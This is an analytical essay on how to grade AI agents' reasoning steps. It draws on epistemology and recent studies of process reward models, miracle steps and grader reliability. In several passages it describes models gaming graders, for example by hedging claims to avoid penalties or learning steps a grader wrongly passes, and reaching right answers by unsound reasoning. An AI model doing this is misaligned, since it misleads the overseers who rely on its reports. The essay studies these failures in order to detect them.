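Lyons also argues that the evidence requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose Truetemp's surgeons gave him an odd sound in his head whose pitch varies with the temperature. He now has evidence, and basing his temperature beliefs on it is reliable. But he has no reason to think the pitch has anything to do with the temperature, so his beliefs seem no better justified than before. Lyons concludes that such beliefs need support from other beliefs. If Truetemp justifiably believed that the pitch tracked the temperature, his temperature beliefs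 would be justified.

In 2011 Goldman, in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, proposed a theory with two components. In the simple form that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, a belief is justified if and only if:

1. The person's total evidence at the time supports it, and
2. A reliable process produced it.

The first clause covers defeat. Goldman's example is Sidney, who read in the morning paper that the afternoon would be sunny and still believes it is sunny while walking through a rainstorm. Sidney doesn't use any process that takes the rain into account, so his belief can't be blamed on a bad process, but his total evidence clearly doesn't support it. Dina's belief and the regraded step 4 fail for the same reason.

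Goldman motivates the second clause with an example in which Shirley and Madeleine have the same evidence for a hypothesis. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.45, and both adopt exactly that. Their confidence fits the evidence equally well, but only Madeleine's is well founded, because she worked the figure out and Shirley guessed.

Renée meets the first clause, and she meets the second if we measure reliability in the actual world, as Goldman suggests. Norman fails the first clause if he has nothing that supports his belief. The case of Truetemp and the sound is harder, because Goldman counts perceptual experiences as evidence when they reliably indicate how things are, and the pitch reliably indicates the temperature.

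The first clause is too strict about forgotten evidence, since Goldman still holds that a belief can stay justified after the believer forgets the evidence for it. An AI agent can lose evidence this way when it replaces a long log with a short summary and later relies on a claim in the summary.

More generally, Beddor worries that two-part theories don't explain why total evidence should matter. If it matters because well-supported beliefs tend to be true, then reliability alone seems to account for justification. A grader still has a practical reason to keep both parts. A success rate averages over many cases and can miss something unusual about the case being graded, like the failure on 1 June, while a judgment about the evidence can miss a flaw in how the agent reasons, like Shirley's guessing.

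With these repairs, the grading rule is to pass a step only if it meets both conditions:

1. Everything the agent had, including anything it left out of the step, supports the claim as strongly as the agent states it. A cue counts as support only if the agent has reason to think it is informative. For a claim carried over from earlier work, include the evidence the agent had when it first made the claim.
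2. The agent reached the claim by a type of inference that meets the threshold on problems with known answers, in the conditions for which its developers built it.

Before acting on a claim, a person should also check that present conditions resemble those in the tests. They can rely on a failed step if separate evidence, such as the 98% record of the agent's hunches, supports its conclusion.

The table gives each theory's verdict on the hunch, the audit conclusion, step 4 with the 1 June failure ignored, and a guess like Shirley's that happens to fit the evidence. The verdicts on step 4 again depend on the assumption that claims based on matching dates are right 80% of the time.

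| Theory | Unexplained hunch | Forged records | 1 June failure ignored | Guess that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | Pass | Fail | Pass, unless ignoring evidence changes the type | Fail |
| Reliabilism with Goldman's account of defeat | Pass, unless the agent has reason to doubt its hunches | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reliabilism measured in ordinary conditions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
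| Approved-list reliabilism | Depends on the list | Pass | Pass, unless ignoring evidence is on the bad list | Fail |
| Evidentialism (fit with the evidence) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Comesaña's hybrid | Fail | Pass | Pass | Depends on whether the guess is based on the evidence |
| Two-part grading rule | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

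## Which steps need a justification: discovery and justification

Applying the two-part rule to every step of the data-job trace would wrongly fail step 2, where the agent guesses that the input file has grown before looking at it. The agent has neither evidence for this claim nor a reliable way of reaching it. But investigations start from unchecked ideas, and an agent that learned not to write them down would have nothing to test. The grader therefore has to decide which steps need a justification before applying the rule.

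### Two questions about an idea

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at an idea from what supports it. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and left the first to psychologists. He thought real thinking is too "vague and fluctuating", and skips too many steps, for any theory to both describe it accurately and be logically complete. He argued that philosophers should instead examine a "rational reconstruction" of the thinking, which sets out its logical connections. He compared this to a mathematician's published proof, which can differ greatly from how the mathematician found the theorem.

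Karl Popper had made a similar distinction in 1934. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he calls the question of how a new idea occurs to someone "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". In his view, logic applies only once there is a statement to examine, when we can ask whether it is testable and whether it contradicts other statements. According to *Values in Science* (Aufrecht 2010), sun worship inspired Johannes Kepler to put the sun at the center of the earth's orbit. On Popper's view, this is no reason to accept or reject Kepler's astronomy.

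Aufrecht reports that Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven meanings of the distinction between discovery and justification in the literature, and two of them would lead a grader to do different things. One separates two stages in time, with discovery first and justification afterwards. The other separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether it is justified, and we can ask both about any claim at any time.

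The two-stage version fits traces badly, because an agent may report, guess and test in any order. In the data-job trace, a grader who exempted the early steps as discovery would miss a misread log in step 1. A grader who treated all the later steps as justification would fail any new guess the agent made there.

The two-question version avoids this problem, but it doesn't settle which steps need support. The guess in step 2 isn't justified, but to know whether that counts against the agent, the grader also has to know whether the agent has committed itself to the claim.

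Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach meant something else. On her reading, both of his contexts describe a scientist's thinking, one as it actually happened and the other as cleaned up for the public. The cleaned-up version must stay close enough to the original for the scientist to accept it as what they meant, so it can turn out to be a bad argument. The same standard is useful for grading a messy trace. The grader may skip false starts and fill in a premise that the agent obviously took for granted, but can't supply the measurement missing from step 5.

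### Good guesses and bad ones

Popper's view gives a grader no basis for judging whether a guess is a good one. Norwood Hanson thought guesses could be judged, because the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ from the reasons for accepting it. He described reasoning that starts from surprising facts and notices that a certain kind of hypothesis, if true, would make them unsurprising. That is a good reason to work out a hypothesis of that kind, but not yet to accept it.

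Step 2 fits this pattern well. The job used to finish but now runs out of memory, which is surprising. This would be much less surprising if the job had more data to read.

Critics reply that Hanson's pattern is too permissive, since many hypotheses would explain the same facts. A second job running on the same machine would explain the failures too. Larry Laudan and others add that the pattern explains how people judge the promise of a hypothesis once they have it, but not how they think of it. Some philosophers therefore divide inquiry into three parts: generating an idea, pursuing it and assessing it. Aufrecht recounts that Thomas Nickles believed even generating ideas can go better or worse, because researchers have developed routines that make fruitful ideas more likely.

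Laudan also showed that the sharp separation of origin from support is fairly recent. In the 17th and 18th centuries, most writers on method, including Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton, held that a theory was justified only if someone had derived it from observations in the proper way. A minority judged a theory by comparing its consequences with observation, and their approach won out after philosophers gave up hope of a method that would deliver certainty. According to Laudan, Reichenbach took the minority's side in this old dispute.

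Kathleen Okruhlik pointed out that scientists can test only the theories somebody has proposed, so if these all share a mistaken assumption, even perfect tests will just pick the best of a bad set. Her example is research on spatial ability, where the competing theories all assumed that men have more of it and that the reason is biological. Similarly, if an agent considers only recent software changes, its best-supported explanation will be a software change even when the real cause is a faulty memory chip. The agent's claim to have found the cause is weaker because it never considered the hardware, so a grader should mark down that claim and doesn't have to fault any particular guess.

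Developers can still reward good guessing in its own right. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained models to write research proposals by searching the literature, simulating debates and overturning common assumptions. In one variant, each action earned credit for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal, neither of which requires the action to have any support. They report that training widened the range of research directions by 27.8% in their main setup, which rewarded only the finished proposal for novelty, feasibility and relevance. A score for promise should stay separate from the grade for justification, because a guess can be promising without any evidence behind it.

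### Whether a belief's origin matters

Reliabilists have difficulty separating a belief's origin from its support, because they judge the belief by its origin. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman calls this origin the belief's "causal ancestry". If sun worship is part of the ancestry of Kepler's belief, the belief seems unjustified however well his later work supported it. Siegel (1980), in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology*, defended Reichenbach against critics who reject the boundary between epistemology and psychology. Reliabilism blurs that boundary by making justification depend on mental processes.

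A reliabilist can reply that a conjecture isn't yet a belief. *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology* describes Goldman's distinction between two uses of "justified". The ex post use applies to beliefs someone already has, while the ex ante use, like propositional justification, doesn't require a belief. Before the agent measured the file, it would not have been justified in believing that the file had grown, but it hadn't concluded that, so there was nothing to fault.

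This reply works for step 2, and it may work for Kepler. If he believed his theory because of the observations he worked through, a reliabilist can say that this work produced the belief, and that sun worship only explains why he considered the idea.

The origin of a guess still matters, because how far we can trust a test depends on the guesses that go into it. Suppose two agents check each suspected cause with a test that passes 90% of true causes and 10% of false ones. If half of the first agent's guesses are true, 90% of the guesses that pass are true. If only one in twenty of the second agent's guesses is true, the figure falls to 32%. A reliabilist who requires 80% reliability would accept the first agent's conclusion and reject the second's, even though both agents ran the same test and got the same result. An internalist who knows how often each agent's guesses are right would reach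 the same verdicts by starting from different odds for each agent.

The number of guesses matters too. An agent that puts ten false causes through this test has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the trace includes only the one that passed, the evidence will look much stronger than it is. So although a guess needs no support, the grader should know how many guesses the agent made and how often its guesses are right.

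### A rule for proposals and assertions

These arguments suggest a rule with three parts:

1. Decide whether each step proposes its claim or asserts it. An agent proposes a claim when it raises it as something to test or explore. It asserts a claim when it states it as true, acts as if it were true or gives it as the answer.
2. Apply the two-part rule to assertions only.
3. Check what each assertion rests on. If it rests on a proposal that has gained no support along the way, fail the assertion.

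Without the third part, the rule would be easy to cheat. A model that loses marks for unsupported assertions could learn to write "perhaps" before every claim and then carry on as though it had established them all. How the model later uses a claim is a better guide to whether the claim needs a justification than how the model words it.

A hedged statement can still need evidence. "Maybe it's the upgrade, so let's check" is a proposal, but "it's probably the upgrade" asserts that the upgrade is likely to be the cause, and the agent needs evidence for that likelihood.

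The rule also has to allow suppositions. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational supposes that it is a fraction and derives a contradiction. The supposition has no support, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it being true. A conclusion can also include its supposition as a condition, as in "if the upgrade doubled memory use per row, the job now needs about twice the memory". The agent has asserted only the connection between the two, so only that connection needs support.

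In the data-job trace, step 2 is a proposal. The agent tests it in step 3, drops it and never relies on it again, so there is no claim to fail. Step 5 fails because the agent states as fact, without having tested it, that the upgrade doubled memory use per row. The same idea would have been acceptable as a proposal, for example "the upgrade may have doubled memory use per row, and running both versions on one file would show whether it did".

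With step 5 reworded like this, the advice in step 6 would get the same grade, because it depends on step 4. But if the agent had advised doubling the job's memory limit "because each row now takes twice as much", that advice would fail however cautiously the agent had worded step 5, because it depends on the doubling being real.

### Right answers after a leap

Mathematical traces contain many steps where a model seems to leap to the right result. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters that developers had trained only on whether its final answers were right. Four annotators examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and found six ways in which it reached right answers through unsound reasoning:

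| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Suddenly writes the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
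| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

The third part of the rule catches overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions, which together make up 39 of the 131 flaws. In both, the model treated a proposal as established.

Miracle Steps are harder to judge. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. After two simple pairs failed, it tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the right answer. Mang and colleagues call this third attempt a Miracle Step because the model didn't derive it.

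Under the proposing and asserting rule, the third attempt is as acceptable as the first two. The model goes wrong just afterwards, when it checks only n = 1 and declares the pair a solution for every n. A general check would have taken one line, since both sides of the equation equal n + 1. The model would still have needed to prove that no other pair works, and its attempt at that proof contained a miscalculation.

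Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers, so they made it answer without showing any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in one benchmark, AIME 2024, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had made a Miracle Step, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw.

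This fits the idea that the model already had the answer and didn't base it on the written steps. But the annotated sample contained only 21 Miracle Steps, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Some of these problems may have had answers that were easier to reach by a shortcut.

Four larger models from 2025 made similar mistakes on 32 questions. Mang and colleagues chose these questions because the small model had answered each of them correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 right answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 (30%), Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini in 12 of 25 (48%). Because the questions were selected this way, the percentages don't measure how often the larger models reach right answers by unsound reasoning in general.

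Mang and colleagues then replaced the reward for right answers with a reward for sound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. After training with this reward, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

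Harmless errors, labeled "outcome irrelevance", rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the model writing out more of its reasoning, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. If they are right, counting errors would partly penalize the model for showing its work.

These gains warrant caution for two reasons. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged whether the final solutions were sound, although a comparison with human experts found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The method also depended on an answer key, because Mang and colleagues discarded problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

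### Why another study found almost none

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite. They found that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, models very rarely gave a right answer with an invalid solution. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference.

They attribute the result to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to be right by luck. Lucky correct answers were much more common when they asked models to pick the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices, and one 7-billion-parameter model did so for 44%.

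The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because AIME problems have a thousand possible answers and Mang and colleagues still found many unsound solutions. Having that many possible answers makes a lucky guess unlikely, but a model can still reproduce an answer it has memorized.

Difficulty probably matters more. Suppose a model solves a problem soundly with probability s, and otherwise reaches the right answer anyway with probability g. If sound solutions always end in the right answer, the share of right answers with unsound reasoning is

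(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

With some invented values:

| Task | Sound solutions (s) | Unsound but right anyway (g) | Right answers with unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mathematics | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Hard mathematics | 10% | 10% | 47% |
| Choosing between two replies | 60% | 50% | 25% |

Bad reasoning is equally likely to reach a right answer in the first two rows. It accounts for a much larger share of the right answers in the second row because that row has so few sound solutions. MATH-500 is easy for recent models, but the small model that Mang and colleagues studied solved fewer than 20% of the harder competition problems on its first attempt.

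The standards also differed. Mang and colleagues counted a solution as unsound if it divided by x without checking that x wasn't zero, but someone comparing it with a reference solution might well accept the omission. Someone grading by the final answer can therefore trust right answers to open-ended questions that the model usually solves, but should trust them much less on problems near the limit of its ability.

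### How scientific agents treat their hypotheses

Scientific agents have to propose hypotheses all the time, so they offer a better test of the rule than school mathematics. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

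For a sample of traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and drew links between them. On 25 traces that people also labeled, the model agreed with the people 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. The links then showed how often certain patterns occurred:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
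|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The evidence leads the agent to a hypothesis | 65% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The agents were fairly good at forming hypotheses that would explain what they had seen, which is the part of inquiry Hanson described. They were much worse at testing and revising those hypotheses, and in 71% of traces the agent never updated a belief.

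These percentages give the share of traces in which a pattern occurs, so a trace in which the agent uses nineteen results and overlooks the twentieth can still count toward the 68%. Some traces may never have contained a refutation, so the 26% doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. Under the rule about proposing and asserting, an untested hypothesis is a fault only if the agent later relies on it, so the 53% includes some harmless guesses.

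Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process by which such agents work can't justify the scientific knowledge they produce. A reliabilist would accept this for some tasks but not others. Agents ignored evidence most often in the tasks with a fixed procedure (82% of traces), yet on the more closely guided of these tasks the best agents succeeded almost every time. Where the procedure already works, overlooking a result may do little harm. In identifying ions and working out molecular structures, an agent's chance of succeeding in every one of four to six runs was below 5%, so for these tasks the conclusion is convincing on either theory.

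### Making agents record their hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built software that enforces something close to the proposing and asserting rule. An agent enters each hypothesis in a register, with its probability estimate and a reason. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 80%, and as refuted only if the probability is at most 20%. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further. It can't refine a hypothesis or merge it with others until it has attached some evidence or reached a verdict, so it can't build one untested guess on another. The register keeps every entry, including the failures, so a grader can count the guesses.

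In the data-job example, the agent could have entered the file's growth in the register as a hypothesis, then lowered its probability after measuring the file. The 77% probability calculated earlier for the upgrade hypothesis would fall just short of the threshold for marking it as supported. The agent could also have entered the claim that the upgrade doubled memory use per row, but it couldn't have developed that claim further without evidence.

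Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the software on questions about which crystal structures a simulation program favors for various compounds, and why. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance of being right and lowered it to 14% after testing. It then gave a refined version a 58% chance, lowered that to 18%, and looked for a different explanation.

They also compared three runs using the register with three runs of an agent that only made and revised plans. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the register, the agent usually followed new evidence with an update. This difference is partly due to how updates were counted. Attaching evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, whereas the planning agent had to express any change of mind in ordinary text. The comparison also didn't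 measure how often the agents' conclusions were right.

A register alone may not improve the conclusions. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model explained only 1.5% of the variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, though they didn't test a register of this kind. Takahara and Mizoguchi found that weaker models used the register poorly. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran some calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

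The register also has a gap where a proposal becomes an assertion. The agent certifies its own evidence and chooses its own starting probabilities, and every hypothesis it started above 70% ended up marked as supported. These may all have been good hypotheses, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Hypotheses it made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already high enough to count as supported, so the threshold did little to make the agent test the combination. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having an independent agent review the evidence. That reviewer could also require every merged hypothesis to pass a new test that it could fail.

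## How to tell whether the grader itself is reliable

An independent reviewer helps only if its own judgments are good. A grade such as "Step 4 is unjustified" is a claim that can be true or false, and a grader can make it with or without good grounds. By the two-part rule, what the grader has seen must support the grade, and graders who judge this way must usually be right. However impressive its results look, a test can measure how often a grader is right only if the tester knows the quality of the steps from another source.

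### The driver and the fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel described the mistake in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge happens to be reliable, but she has no evidence about it either way. One day she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this for weeks with different readings. The gauge ends up with a perfect record, so she concludes that it is reliable.

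Under simple reliabilism, every step of Roxanne's reasoning seems justified, because her eyesight, the gauge and her deductions are all reliable. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that generalizing from many days of readings isn't the whole problem. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would "prove" that it was always right.

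Titelbaum's diagnosis is that Roxanne's test is a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if:

1. The investigator has no justification for the claim at the start.
2. She knows in advance that she won't end up with justification for thinking it false.
3. She knows in advance that if it is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. Even if every story is true, the king shouldn't believe the jester is a ladies' man, because he would have heard such stories anyway. A dipstick in Roxanne's tank would be a better test, because its reading could differ from the gauge's.

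According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. But theories that demand such a reason first seem to lead to widespread skepticism, because we would have to check our senses before using them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston thought that if we can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that perception is reliable, we can use those beliefs to justify trusting perception, even though this check is circular.

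Perhaps we can check perception as a whole only by relying on perception. Someone testing a grader can usually compare its grades with evidence that doesn't come from the grader, so they should insist on a check that the grader could fail.

### Labels from the same source

Comparing a grader's labels with its own earlier labels repeats Roxanne's test, except that it can reveal inconsistency. A less obvious version of this test is common. Suppose a developer has a large model label 10,000 steps, trains a small grader on 9,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. The small grader will fail if it learns badly. But if the large model always marks causal claims based on a matching date as correct, the test will reward the small grader for doing the same.

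Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, built and tested a grader for scientific reasoning that uses tools such as chemistry software. An automatic pipeline labeled the steps. It failed any tool call that crashed or returned nothing, and passed other steps if sampled continuations reached the known answer often enough. A language model judged how the tools were used. They trained the grader on most of the labeled traces, and it scored 0.77 on the rest, slightly ahead of GPT-5-Mini at 0.76. Experts helped filter some of the data, but the score still mainly measures how well the grader reproduces the pipeline's judgments.

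Their other tests are more informative. A model trained with this grader's rewards answered 54.6% of questions about molecules correctly, compared with 40.2% for one trained with an outcome grader. Faulty labels could easily have prevented that gain. The gain shows that the grader helps a model get right answers, but it doesn't show that the grader can recognize sound steps.

Comparing a grader with a different model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two graders that are each right on about 80% of steps, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 68% of them, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Two graders that make the same errors will agree on every step. So 95% agreement could come from two graders that are each right about 97% of the time and make unrelated errors, or from two that are each right only 80% of the time and share most of their mistakes.

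### What graders gain from knowing the answer

Another way to overrate a grader is to test it with the right answer in front of it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured the difference this makes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, in numbered steps. Nobody planted any errors. The 237 traces fell into three groups:

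- 130 had a right answer and no error.
- 83 had a wrong answer.
- 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

Eight models then judged whether each trace contained a false step and, if so, which false step came first. The table gives their average results when they saw only the trace, when they also saw the right answer described as unverified, and when they also saw it described as known to be correct.

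| What the grader saw | Balanced accuracy | First error correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| The trace only | 0.637 | 26% |
| The trace and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 29% |
| The trace and a certified answer | 0.796 | 38% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces that a grader flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. When the graders were not given the answer, their scores ranged from 0.525 for a DeepSeek model that flagged nearly every trace to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5.

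The improvement in detecting errors came from the traces with wrong answers, where certification raised the share that graders flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed traces with right answers, the share fell by 8 points (95% interval from −20 to +3). This is no evidence of better error detection in that group, though the group is too small to establish a decline.

A program that compared final answers without reading the steps would have scored 0.888 on these traces, higher than the graders' average. It would have passed every clean trace and flagged 83 of the 107 flawed ones, but missed all 24 in which only the reasoning was wrong.

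### Swapping the answer

Those comparisons are between different traces, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept each trace fixed and changed the answer shown to seven of the graders. They took 82 traces with wrong answers and told the graders that the trace's answer was known to be correct. The graders flagged these traces 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no answer.

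The false answer even made graders pass traces in which they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a grader working without an answer had correctly identified the faulty step. Graders passed 98 of these traces when given the false answer, compared with only 2 when given the true one.

The reverse swap used 50 clean traces. The graders were falsely told that another model's wrong answer was correct, and they flagged the clean traces 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a reasoning step labeled sound in the study, rather than the conclusion.

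Stronger graders were no safer from being misled by false answers. Fable 5's flag rate on the flawed traces fell from 83% to 19% when it was given a false reference answer that matched their conclusions. False reference answers also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues judged the benchmark's own answer faulty for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

A grader can reasonably take a trustworthy answer into account, because a trace with the right answer is less likely to contain an error. But the grade then partly reflects the answer. If an engineer tells the grader of the data-job trace that the upgrade was to blame, the grader will probably rate step 4 higher, although the agent's evidence for it hasn't changed.

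The grader should therefore record a grade before learning the cause. Yeadon and colleagues tried this by letting graders revise an earlier verdict after seeing the certified answer. The graders then located the first error 42% of the time, the best result of any arrangement. But seeing the answer also led them to withdraw some correct flags, so it makes sense to keep both the first and revised grades.

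### How well annotators agree

To score the graders, Yeadon and colleagues needed their own labels for the traces. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled all of them and argued over the results. On the traces that both the physicists and the models had covered, they agreed as follows:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% |
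| Does the trace contain an error? | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error, where both named one? | 51.4% |

The 79.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two sides would have agreed about half the time by chance if each had marked about 45% of traces as flawed, as the final labels do. The 51.4% agreement on the exact step is well above the roughly 15% expected by chance, but the two sides still chose different steps nearly half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label, and those decisions determined the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed traces with right answers.

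A grader's low score for locating errors may therefore be partly due to uncertainty about which step is wrong. On 19 traces where the people, the models and the final label all picked the same step, graders without the answer found it 38% of the time, compared with 26% overall, though these were probably also the most obvious errors.

Only 2 of the 24 flawed traces with right answers lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a mute on the bridge makes a violin's resonance frequency go up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. In the other 22, the model corrected the error, made it while exploring, made a false side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the result.

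A first-error label treats all 24 traces alike. Someone who wants to rely on every line should reject them all, but someone who needs only the conclusion should mainly worry about those two.

The annotation rules also limit what the study shows about justification. Annotators looked for false claims and didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because it lacked support. Under those rules, step 5 of the data-job trace would pass if the upgrade really had doubled memory use per row. A grader could do well on these traces and still be poor at noticing missing evidence.

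### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate grader can be wrong most of the time when it flags a step. Suppose 5% of steps are bad, and a grader catches 70% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 steps:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Good steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All steps | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right (about 27%). The grader is still useful, because 15 of the 870 steps it passes are bad (1.7%), compared with 5% of all steps. But if a developer punished the model for every flagged step, nearly three quarters of the punished steps would be good.

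On a benchmark where half the steps are bad, 87.5% of the same grader's flags would be correct. So the share of correct flags on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in a new setting, unless bad steps are about equally common in both. The catch rate and the false-flag rate are better guides, though they also change if the errors become subtler.

A second grader can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's. With the same two rates, it would confirm about 25 of the 35 correct flags and 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 72% of the confirmed flags would be right. If it shared all of the first grader's mistakes, it would confirm all 130 flags.

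Anyone using a grader to measure how often a type of inference succeeds should also correct for its errors. The grader in the table flags 13% of steps, though only 5% are bad. If we know its two error rates, we can recover the true share:

share of bad steps = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5%.

The correction is fragile when bad steps are rare. If the false-flag rate were really 12%, the same formula would give 1.7%.

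Base rates also complicate comparisons between kinds of steps. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.83 on ordinary steps and 0.53 on steps that call a tool. The score for random guessing also fell, from 0.61 to 0.35, so most of GPT-5-Mini's drop may come from a different mix of good and bad steps rather than a failure to transfer.

### What training does to a grader

So far we have assumed that the grader doesn't affect the steps it grades. In training, though, the model changes in response to the grades and can learn to produce steps that the grader wrongly passes.

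Testing a grader often reveals many errors. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter grader on PRMBench, a benchmark for judging single steps. It failed only 4.3% of the good steps but passed 69.3% of the bad ones. They attribute such leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, for example, 73.1% of steps are correct, so a grader trained to fit each label separately will tend to pass uncertain steps.

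Passing bad steps does lasting damage when a grader selects among candidate solutions. Suppose a fraction p of the candidates are sound, and the grader passes every sound one and a fraction a of the others. However many candidates it sees, the chance that the one it picks is sound can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If one candidate solution in five is sound and the grader passes 69% of the unsound ones, then on average at most 27% of the solutions it passes will be sound, however many candidates it grades. If it passes 47% of the unsound ones, the limit rises to 35%. A grader that never passes an unsound solution has no such limit, even if it rejects some sound ones, because with enough candidates it will eventually pass a sound one.

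Agrawal and colleagues retrained the grader to score a good step above a bad one at the same point in a solution. Some of the bad examples were premature steps, taken from later in the same solution. The share of bad steps it passed fell to 47.1%, while the share of good steps it failed rose to 12.7%. A small model trained with the new grader solved 42.5% of grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% with the old one, but did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks.

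A grader can also become less reliable without changing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accuracy on the original data doesn't guarantee accuracy on the outputs that training produces. Suppose a model writes 100 bad steps in every 1,000. The grader catches 90% of the 95 ordinary mistakes but none of the other 5, which are confident, false claims to have ruled out other causes. Overall, it catches about 86% of bad steps. Training then cuts the ordinary mistakes to 10 and raises the false claims to 40, so the grader catches only 9 of 50, or 18%. The number of bad steps it catches has fallen by about 90%, but the total number has fallen by half.

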